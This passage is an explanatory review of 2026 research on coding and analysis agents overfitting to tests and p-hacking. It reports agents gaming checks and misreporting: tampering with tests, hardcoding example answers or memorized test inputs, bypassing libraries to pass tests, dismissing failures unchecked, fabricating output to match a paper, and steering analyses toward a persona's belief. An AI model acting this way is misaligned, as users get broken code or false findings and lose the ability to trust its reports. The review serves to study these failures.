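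Programmers call this test overfitting: the code passes the tests available during the work but fails others that check the same requirement. The problem is older than language models, and researchers who built earlier automatic repair programs learned to distinguish "plausible" patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) credits a study of student projects from that period, *Is the cure worse than the disease?*, with showing that the problem was serious. An agent can overfit without being dishonest or changing the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) counts overfitting separately from tampering in training runs of one of the team's models: 30.0% of runs overfitted to visible tests, 3.7% tampered with the tests, and 8.3% tampered with the machinery that runs them.

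### How far a reused test set can mislead

In a simpler, statistical version of the problem, the tests are *n* cases drawn at random from all the cases the user cares about, and a candidate program's score is the share it gets right. If nobody looked at the cases while writing the program, its score may be too high or too low by luck, but these errors average out to zero. If somebody scores *k* candidates and keeps the best, the winning score is too high on average, because the top score tends to go to a candidate that was lucky.

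If all *k* candidates were written before anyone saw a score, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy, on average, by at most

√(ln *k* / 2*n*)

For 100 candidates and 500 cases, that is 6.8 percentage points.

The bound follows from Hoeffding's lemma. A candidate's luck, *X*, is its score minus its true accuracy. For any positive number λ, the average of exp(λ*X*) is at most exp(λ²/(8*n*)). The largest of *k* such exponentials can't exceed their sum, so its average is at most *k* · exp(λ²/(8*n*)). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the luckiest candidate's average luck is at most (ln *k*)/λ + λ/(8*n*). This bound is smallest when λ = √(8*n* ln *k*), which gives the formula above.

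Because of the logarithm, extra candidates do little harm. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the limit only from 6.8 points to 9.6. The number of cases matters far more. Cutting the cases from 500 to 20 raises the limit for 100 candidates from 6.8 points to 34.

This guarantee no longer holds when each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. In the worst case, the inflation then grows on the order of √(*k*/*n*), so a hundred times as many candidates can inflate the score ten times as much, until it reaches 100%.

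To see how, suppose somebody flips a coin to decide the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions. No method can average better than 50% on new questions decided this way. One person fills in 100 answer sheets at random, has them all scored, and submits the best. A second person has the same 100 sheets scored, reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

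| Sheets scored | Expected score of the best sheet | Expected score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 87% | 50% |

The first person benefits from luck on only one sheet, while the second benefits a little from luck on every sheet, by learning something about the answer key from each score. An agent does something similar when it keeps the lines from each attempt that made one more test pass.

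Few agents would come near this worst case, since they also use failures to work out what the bug is. But real projects can do worse than either formula suggests, because both formulas assume the tests are a random sample of the cases that matter, and programmers write tests for the cases they happen to think of. If nobody thought of the year 2400, no calculation based on the four original tests would reveal the error.

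One recent experiment came close to the random-sample setting. In the Optimization part of *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five coding models improve working AI agents on five existing benchmarks. They split each benchmark's cases into a held-out set and a development set, whose scores the coding model could see after each submission. They kept the submission with the best development score. On average, that submission beat the starting agent by 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 points on the held-out ones.

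Selection alone could explain a difference of that size. The development sets averaged 22 cases, and with so few, choosing the best of even ten independent candidates can inflate the score by up to 23 points. But the researchers also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs. On one benchmark, a coding model sorted tasks by keyword and gave the agent a playbook for each category it had seen. That raised the development score by 59.4 points and lowered the held-out score by 15.1.

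### What hidden tests find after a repair

Ahmed and colleagues measured overfitting on 449 real issues, mostly bug reports, from SWE-bench, a standard collection from open-source Python projects. Bug reports seldom come with tests, so one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the report. The researchers then ran the project's real tests, which neither system had seen. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (22%) failed the real ones.

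For the other 220 reports, the model received the failing test and its error output and could revise its patch for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 patches then passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the real tests. Patches that passed the generated test on the first try were right 78% of the time, compared with 36% for those that passed only after revision. With GPT-4o, an older model, the figures were 67% and 41%.

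One of the repairs shows how this happens. Django, a popular framework for building websites, displayed stored data in the wrong format on its administration pages. After the first patch failed the generated test, the model wrote another that converted the data correctly and passed. But some values can't be converted, and the revised patch displayed an "empty" placeholder for them when Django should show them as they are. The generated test missed this error because it contained only one value, which could be converted.

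Overfitting explains only part of the drop from 78% to 36%. Reports for which the first patch failed are probably harder, which by itself makes a later pass less likely to be right, as in the earlier table of 1,000 tasks. Some of the generated tests were also wrong, so fitting the code to them made it worse. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate these causes.

Revision also helped less than it seemed to. Eight of the 22 revised patches were correct, but one of those eight was for a report that already had a correct patch, and revision made two other correct patches wrong, so the net gain was five.

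Ahmed and colleagues tried hiding the test and telling the model only whether it passed, and they also withheld the other hints. This didn't solve the problem, since 8 of the 14 patches that then passed failed the real tests. The numbers are too small to tell whether 8 out of 14 is better than 14 out of 22. The random answer sheets suggest one reason hiding the test wasn't enough, since the second person there also saw only the scores and never the answer to any question.

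Better tests helped much more. When the researchers let the model work from the real tests, 223 patches passed them, and only 13 of those (6%) broke something else in the project.

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), more rounds of work did not eliminate the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and in several settings the gap grew, so stopping too soon isn't the only reason agents overfit. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one joined them, grouped the rows and filtered the groups. Agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests in most settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored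 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones.

The gap can grow even as the program improves, if both scores rise but the visible one rises faster. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means exploiting a measure of success without achieving the real goal. That label is too broad, because an agent can honestly build features that work separately but not together. Either way, the visible score overstates how much of the program works.

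### Passing by an unexpected route

Sometimes a patch passes because the test does not distinguish the requested behaviour from something similar. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an example from 118 repair attempts by two small open models on 31 tasks. Programs often briefly hold back printed text, and the "flush" command makes them send it immediately. In one part of Django, that command did nothing. The official test prints "Working...", calls flush, prints "OK", and checks whether the underlying output received a flush at any point.

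One model changed the printing code so that every print also triggered a flush. The test passed, although the flush command still did nothing. The patch also made printing crash for any output that had no flush command. The other model repaired the command, and its patch passed the same test. A trace of the unchanged test showed that, with the first patch, every recorded flush came from printing. When Gao cleared the recorded flushes just before calling the command, the call produced a new flush only with the second patch.

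In another of Gao's cases, a patch corrected the sort order described in the bug report and passed all six final checks, but broke a related sort order. An existing Django test would have caught this, but it wasn't among the checks for that repair. These cases show how a pass can mislead, but not how often, because Gao chose them for close study.

An agent can also pass the tests and deliver the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, code that other programs can reuse. A library displays nothing by itself, so 222 tests checked its behaviour through a demonstration page.

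In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests at any time but saw only their names and results. Eleven of those runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161. But in seven of the twelve, the agent had written some of the table's behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was either missing or unused. When the researchers disabled the column-resizing code in one of these libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of the 29 in a properly built version. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

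Half of the twelve runs included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", but Ma and colleagues conclude that no agent used them that way. In all three of one agent's runs with this instruction, the demonstration page did use the library. In both runs where the other agent used the tests, the page bypassed three of the four parts of the library that the researchers audited. Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were fair and the tested behaviour really worked. Access to the tests also helped. In four runs the agent passed all 222 tests with a library that the page actually used, which no agent managed without access to the tests.

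The Creation part of *AgentSWE* had a similar result with far fewer visible cases. Coding models built new AI agents from written requirements, with two example cases to try them on. Eleven of the 50 runs ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on six held-out cases. One of these agents had the answers to its two example cases written into its code.

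This gap is much larger than the one in the Optimization part, and it measures something different, because the researchers deliberately wrote held-out cases for requirements that the examples left out. Many of the delivered agents also crashed or ran out of time, so a low score doesn't always mean overfitting. In a follow-up on two of the tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised the held-out score by about 30 points, but providing four brought no further gain.

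### When agents write the tests themselves

An agent that also writes its own tests can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both the code and the tests, in which case the incorrect code will pass.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, had ten coding agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages, each of which extended the agent's own earlier code. The agents could write and run any tests they wanted. Hidden tests also checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Passing the agent's own tests was therefore very weak evidence that the code worked.

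These figures also imply a false pass rate of about 70%. Agents ended 73.8% of all stages with their own tests passing, including about 77% of the stages that were right and about 70% of those that were wrong. In the earlier examples, the false pass rate of a single check was 10% or 40%.

A stage that ended with the agent's own tests passing was right 71% of the time when the previous stage had passed the hidden tests, but only 24.5% of the time when the previous stage had failed them. The agents were building on broken code without knowing that anything had failed, so the drop is not an effect of repeated repair. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its new tests rarely went back to the older requirements.

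Unclear instructions explain little of this. The researchers sampled 60 stages in which the agent had tested every listed requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. None of these stages followed a failed one. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the first failing hidden test expected. In the other 26, that behaviour followed from the specifications or the existing code.

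Agents also explained away failures of their own tests. They ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of those they attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older problem. They had first run the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23 of the 321, though doing so would have settled the question. Some of these explanations may have been right, because 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. But if an agent dismisses failures without checking, it will accept almost any code, whatever the results of its own tests.

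### Signs of a lucky pass

The path an agent took to a passing patch may indicate how much the pass is worth. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 successful runs on 47 SWE-bench tasks. For each task, they combined several successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They scored each run by how much of a known route it covered and how directly it moved from reading the code to changing it and testing the change. They called the 122 lowest-scoring runs (10.7% of the total) "lucky passes". The rate of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Newer models did not always have lower rates, since the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 18.7%.

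In 42 of the lucky passes, the agent made one poorly planned attempt after another until something worked, like the agent with eleven patches. In another 41, it made only part of the repair and passed because the tests were incomplete. The remaining cases included agents that barely tested their work, agents that wandered through irrelevant files, and 15 that had found an unusual but valid solution.

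The name overstates what the study measured. Sahoo and colleagues scored how the agents worked, not whether their patches would pass stricter tests, and a clumsy search can still produce a good patch. The 10.7% also depends on where they set the cutoff. The 41 partial repairs are the most worrying group, but the researchers identified them by comparing them with other agents' solutions, which doesn't prove that anything is missing.

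The length of the code is another clue, and a reader can check it without access to the log. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) had language models infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, with no written description. In 42 runs the final program failed on held-out examples, and in 36 of those it had matched every visible one. The failed programs averaged 834 characters, against 250 for the successful ones. Programs that grew at every stage did worst, typically because the model kept adding code for particular examples. Of the programs that became steadily simpler, 94% were correct. Harder tasks need longer programs, which explains part of the difference, but simplification remained a good sign after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. In an extreme case of the opposite, from *SpecBench*, one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of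 memorized test inputs.

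## Agents that run many analyses and report one

When a coding agent fits a patch to the visible tests, hidden tests can expose it. Data analysis seldom has an equivalent check, because nobody knows the right answer to compare with the agent's estimate. An analysis usually counts as successful if its result is statistically significant or supports the hypothesis, and an agent can find such a result within minutes.

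Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, describes giving Claude Code a behavioural dataset of 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent replied that it had run all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons. Its strongest significant finding was that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). If the dataset had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs to test, and 45 independent tests of pure noise would produce at least one p-value that low 58% of the time. Because the agent said it had searched the whole dataset, a careful reader could discount the finding.

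Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March had adopted coding agents that write and run analysis code.

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, covering the outcome, sample, controls and model. An agent that tries many specifications can introduce bias when it decides which ones to explore, and again when it selects one to report. Suppose a dataset contains two measures of immigration. Specifications that use the first measure give an average effect of +2, and those that use the second give an average of −2. An agent that uses both equally often gets an average of 0. If it uses the first measure three quarters of the time, its average rises to +1. If it then reports a specification with an effect of +3, exploration has added one point to the reported effect and selection has added two.

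A reader with the full list of results would see at once that +3 is unusually high. The one point that exploration added is harder to notice, because the whole list is skewed in the same direction.

### Opposing beliefs, same data

Miao and colleagues, whose agents fitted a hundred models for about $1.68, measured both kinds of bias. They chose four questions that divide researchers: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they wrote two personas, which were short descriptions of scientists with firm and opposing opinions. On immigration and coffee, the personas disagreed about the direction of the effect. On the other two, one believed there was an effect and the other was sceptical.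 Every agent received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to find a particular result.

Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, examining the results before starting the next round. Each agent was instructed to vary the outcome, the exposure measure, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, the construction of variables and the controls. It then had to choose one of its hundred models as the main finding. The experiment used 20 agents per persona on each of four questions and produced 160 reports. The agents ran on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

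Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with people on the immigration question, because 42 research teams with known opinions had already analysed the same international survey. Each team estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces support, while teams that favoured it tended to find the opposite. On average, the two groups' estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points. Agents with opposing personas differed by 2.0, which Miao and colleagues calculate as 72% of the human gap.

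That percentage partly depends on how strongly the personas were worded. The human researchers held their own beliefs with varying conviction, whereas each agent received a paragraph of strong views. Milder personas might have produced a smaller gap. The result shows that agents can disagree almost as much as people do, but it doesn't measure how biased agents are when nobody gives them an opinion.

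The agents' reports also differed far more in statistical significance than the researchers' did. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant. The two camps' average z-statistics were 0.6 apart among the researchers and 5.7 apart among the agents. A reader who looked mainly at significance would therefore have seen a sharper conflict among the agents than among the researchers.

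To test whether the agents would disagree even without a real effect, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years. This broke the link between immigration and attitudes but left the rest of the data intact. Agents with opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points that came entirely from their choices. This was only 40% of the gap in the real data. The gap was probably larger there because different measures of immigration are associated with welfare attitudes in different ways, and shuffling removes those associations.

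### How the gap grew

Miao and colleagues logged every model, so they could see when the personas' results diverged. In the first round, opposing personas produced nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened steadily as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. Miao and colleagues attribute the growth between the first and tenth rounds to exploration, and any further growth between the average tenth-round model and the agent's final choice to selection. Both contributed substantially on every question, so even a model picked at random from the tenth round would have leaned towards the agent's persona.

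The choice of how to measure immigration affected the immigration results most. A researcher can use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (how many people have recently arrived or left). With the other choices held constant, models that used stocks were much more likely to estimate that immigration had a negative effect on support for welfare, and models that used flows were more likely to estimate a positive one. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using flows. They also favoured other choices more strongly the more positive the results those choices usually gave.

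The agents' notes suggest how this happened without any decision to cheat. Two agents with opposing personas ran almost the same simple regression and got almost the same negative estimates, but only one looked for a flaw in them. The anti-immigration agent recorded the estimates as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that they probably reflected other differences between countries, and planned to add country fixed effects, which adjust for stable national differences. Adding them is a standard response to a real problem. It was also not a reliable way to get the answer the agent preferred, since country fixed effects made a positive result slightly less likely across all the agents' models.

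A coding agent fits its patches to the tests in a similar way. Each new model is a reasonable response to the last results, but the agent responds to only some results, and that selection causes the bias.

### What the reviewers could see

Most of the reports looked sound. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a summary of each reported analysis, including its outcome, sample, controls and method, and asked whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The reviewer, which used a different company's model from the one that did the analyses, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40, without knowing that an AI had produced them or which persona it had. A majority of the three reviewers passed 31 of these (78%). The AI reviewer passed reports from opposing personas at similar rates, and the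 gaps described above come only from reports that it passed.

Another AI agent had checked the analyses and repaired faulty standard errors and tests before the final review, so the 86% pass rate describes corrected work. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), but two reviewers who passed analyses at random, at rates of 86% and 78%, would match about as often. The pass rates are evidence that the analyses lacked obvious faults, but weaker evidence that reviewers can reliably tell good analyses from bad.

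Even a perfect reviewer could not have detected the selection from the same summaries, because each summary describes one model and omits the other 99. A reviewer could notice an indefensible choice of controls, but not that the agent had tried several defensible sets and preferred the one that suited its persona. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues also reviewed the models that the agents had tried but not reported, and added agents without any stated opinion. Of more than 6,000 models, 4,392 passed review, and 71% of those gave a negative estimate. An agent could therefore report either sign without an error that a reviewer would recognize. Miao and colleagues use this collection to calculate what they call an m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run.

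### Studies in which a stated belief changed little

Other experiments found that a belief alone had much less effect. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) describes 640 sessions with agents on data from four null results. According to Miao and colleagues, instructions that were neutral or only suggested a direction shifted the estimates modestly at most.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, reports a similar result from nearly 5,000 runs. Agents based on four models tested three hypotheses, each on a different dataset: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. Describing the hypothesis to agents as plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference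 compared with asking them to look for support.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, because they used the same immigration survey as Miao and colleagues. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions, and 20 times each with an opening sentence that gave the agent the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Claude Code concluded that the data supported this hypothesis in 2 of the 20 neutral runs and 5 of the 20 runs with the belief. Codex did so in 3 and 4 runs, respectively. Neither the counts nor the estimates shifted detectably.

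Traces of the belief appeared in individual runs. In one, Claude Code wrote that it expected the hypothesis to be supported and would design its test to be better able to detect an effect. In another, it adopted a weaker rule for declaring support than in the corresponding neutral run, then declared support at exactly p = 0.050, which the neutral run's rule would not have allowed.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

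| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent received a belief | A paragraph of strong views, with a reminder before every round | A description of the hypothesis as plausible or implausible | One opening sentence |
| Comparison | Opposing beliefs | Opposing beliefs | One belief against none |
| Amount of searching | 100 models, in ten rounds | Up to the agent, for at most an hour | Up to the agent, after writing a plan |
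| What the agent reported | One model out of 100 | One estimate and a verdict | All its models and a verdict |
| Effect of the belief | 72% of the human gap | Modest | None detected |

The brand of agent doesn't explain the disagreement, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced Claude Code with Codex. The freedom to choose what to estimate doesn't explain it either, since they found a similar gap when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, as Bertran and colleagues required. The models in Alizadeh and colleagues' study were newer and might resist a persona better, but that wouldn't explain why a belief also had little effect on the models in Bertran and colleagues' study, which were older than the one Miao and colleagues mainly used.

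The length and structure of the search more likely explain the difference. Miao and colleagues would also have found almost no effect if they had stopped after the first ten models. Their gap depended on agents repeatedly revising their approach, with a reminder of their perspective before each revision. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, but it wrote a plan first and received no reminders. Its reports also covered all of those models, which left less room for selection than reporting one model in a hundred.

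Alizadeh and colleagues may also have missed a real effect. They compared a belief with no belief, which should give a smaller difference than comparing two opposing beliefs. With 20 runs in each condition, a rise from 2 supportive verdicts to 5 is compatible with anything from a small fall to an increase of nearly 40 percentage points. So their result contradicts Miao and colleagues' less strongly than it first appears to. An experiment that kept the hundred models but removed the reminders would help separate the explanations.

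### When the instructions ask for a result

The studies agree much more closely about instructions that ask an agent to find support. In Asher and colleagues' sessions, explicit instructions could lead agents to inflate their estimates. Miao and colleagues describe such instructions as a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. A user may apply this kind of pressure unintentionally by repeatedly asking whether another reasonable analysis might come out better.

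Bertran and colleagues tested two levels of pressure on agents to support a hypothesis. The weaker instructions asked agents to look for supporting specifications within conventional practice, and the stronger ones openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the stronger instructions and instructions that called the hypothesis implausible by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming question.

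In this study, an AI auditor caught many of the biased analyses. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs in which the agent had neutral instructions or a simple expectation, but 53% and 57% of runs under the two levels of pressure. Its rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. Unlike the reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study, this auditor read the whole transcript, including the code and intermediate results, so it could see an agent searching. These agents also searched more blatantly and overstated their findings more often, which gave the auditor more to find. Requests for support produced larger shifts than simple expectations did, but they also left more evidence in the transcript.

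Alizadeh and colleagues found that pressure can change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. When they asked agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. The proportion of its statistical models that showed a significant effect in the predicted direction rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

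This happened partly because Claude Code set a standard of evidence in advance less often. With neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans included an explicit rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under pressure, only 8 plans had a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. In one run, the agent introduced a new standard after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. Those 18 estimates came from overlapping data, so they would tend to point the same way even if there were no effect.

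But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Of the 20 runs, 18 ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. An explicit rule gives a reader something to check, but it didn't stop the agent from reaching the conclusion the instructions favoured. It also matters whether the agent applies the rule. In neutral runs, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 2 of 20 under pressure.

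Codex changed much less, from 3 verdicts of support to 5. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the instruction didn't steer its choice of models at all. But the share of its models with a significant effect in the opposite direction fell from 16% to 5%, as it would if Codex were avoiding unwelcome results. This drop may be due to chance, so it is safer to say only that Alizadeh and colleagues didn't detect any steering.

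Asking agents to match a published result can also hide failures. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents received a study's data, code and paper. Instructions that encouraged them to search for the published result raised Codex's accuracy in reproducing it from 62% to 74%, and Claude Code's from 93% to 94%. That improvement is weak evidence of better analysis, because the agents already had the answer. Both agents at first correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis, but then fabricated plausible output and filled the gaps with numbers from the paper.

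### Significant findings in pure noise

Even an ordinary request for something interesting can produce misleading p-values. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling and defensible finding. The share of reported results that were significant ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for the highest-scoring agent, far above the nominal 5%. It was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

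Reporting the best of about 15 independent tests would match the lowest rate, and reporting the best of about 76 would match the highest. In Simmons and colleagues' simulation, using all four researcher freedoms produced a rate of 61%. Asking for a compelling finding encouraged this result, because few people would call a null result compelling. But a user who makes such a request may still read the p-value as if the agent had planned the test in advance.

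The agents often tried to correct for running many tests, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that these corrections failed because the agents had already used the data to decide which tests to count. For example, suppose an agent looks at twenty charts, tests the three that look promising, and makes its threshold three times stricter. The stricter threshold corrects for the three tests but not for using the data to choose them from twenty.

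They also tested whether an agent's choice of analysis depended on the results, by rerunning the agent on random portions of the same data and checking how often it chose its original analysis. If the choice doesn't depend on the results, the agent should choose that analysis equally often whether or not it looks favourable. The agents varied widely. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its original analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On the immigration survey, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's claim that it avoided searching for significance is therefore poor evidence that it did.

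### Agents with no view to defend

Agents also reach different conclusions when nobody gives them an opinion or asks for an exciting result. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents, working in isolation, the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked six questions about how the market had changed. The median agent took 53 minutes and cost $3.17.

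One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found that it had fallen by about 5% a year. Both answers are correct, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the period. Within each group, the agents' results were almost identical. A user who wanted a particular answer could get it without asking for it, by running several agents and forwarding only the preferred report, like the programmer who started five agents on one bug. Two runs chosen at random from these 150 give opposite answers 48% of the time, and five runs include both answers 91% of the time.

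The choice of model also affects the result. To measure how efficiently the market sets prices, 87% of the agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change helps predict the next. All the agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 chose the variance ratio instead. A user who tries two models and keeps the better result has therefore made an analysis choice, even if neither agent tried more than one analysis.

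Agreement among agents can also be misleading. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend, though some first took logarithms of the data. In an earlier study of human teams, whose questions were partly different, 58% instead calculated the change from one period to the next. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged a trend line. But if agents built on similar models share a habit, a hundred of them can repeat the same questionable choice, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent analysts.

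Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written criticism from two AI reviewers. Many agents changed their analyses, but about as many moved away from the typical estimate as towards it, so the overall disagreement hardly changed. When the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, they copied them. This reduced the disagreement on most questions, but the five reports measured trading volume in different ways. After seeing them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Since so many agents switched in both directions, they probably had no strong reason for their original choice.

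All these experiments give the agents a question. The Social Catalyst Lab's APE project comes closer to unsupervised research, because its agents use real data to write complete economics papers about the effects of policies, without human guidance. For *Claude Code 35* (2026), which Digital Humanities Now republished, the economist Scott Cunningham collected all 651 of the project's papers and had OpenAI's models analyse them. He was investigating whether the agents p-hack, and was especially interested in what they believe about how people present research. An unusual number of p-values just below 0.05 in finished papers would suggest that authors had selected their results. But the real effects are unknown, and a manuscript doesn't show which analyses its author tried and dropped. Researchers therefore can't use the papers alone to separate exploration from selection, as they can with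 Miao and colleagues' logs.

### Choosing the experiment with the best test score

Automated systems that do machine-learning research also have to decide which experiments to pursue and which to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can run experiments and write a paper about them without human help.

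Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, compare versions on the second (the validation data), and keep the third (the test data) for a final measurement. Choosing a version by its test score inflates the winning score, just as with visible cases.

The researchers first examined how the systems chose datasets. They offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, labeled only with random codes and, in some runs, the best previous scores. Without the scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose from all levels of difficulty about equally. With them, the share of its choices from the easiest fifth rose from 18% to 47%. In 82% of the runs in which Agent Laboratory chose any datasets, it took the first four on the list, whichever datasets they were.

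To test how the systems selected results, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates ranked clearly from best to worst on the training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. Each system chose a candidate 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

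| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

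The AI Scientist v2 never selected the worst candidate for further work or publication with the original scores, but selected it 49% of the time once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose less, from 1% to 10%. Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the increases. A researcher should also suspect a mistake when a model does badly on training and validation data but best on the test data.

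The reversed scores show how the systems choose, but not how much their selection inflates published results. The formula for the best of several independent candidates gives an average exaggeration of at most 0.9 percentage points in accuracy when choosing among five on this study's 10,000 test cases. The exaggeration could be larger with fewer test cases, or if the system used each score to design its next experiment.

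Both systems date from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. The component that chose among the experiments had access to their test scores, so the bias could arise without any intention to mislead, or even an instruction to find a good result. A developer could prevent this form of selection by withholding the scores until the system has chosen.

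## Where the comparison with p-hacking holds and where it fails

A defender of coding agents could accept the evidence about data analysis and still object that debugging is different. Programmers expect to fail, read the error message and try again. It is normal for a patch to work only after ten failed attempts, and human programmers aren't usually asked to list the failures.

The objection has some force, because debugging starts from a failure that anyone can reproduce and that must have a cause. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (*How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, 2008) separates finding the cause of a known effect from establishing that an effect exists, because the two are open to different errors. A researcher who searches pure noise for a correlation may report an effect that isn't there. An agent debugging a reproducible failure knows there is a cause to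 find, though it may settle on the wrong one.

A fix can also come with an explanation. Suppose the agent's eleventh patch stops two parts of the program from writing to the same file at once, and the agent reports that these simultaneous writes caused the failure. If the explanation is right, it gives the programmer a reason to trust the patch beyond the test results. But the agent wrote the explanation after seeing the failures, and it could have written an equally fluent one for a wrong patch.

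### Explanations fitted afterwards

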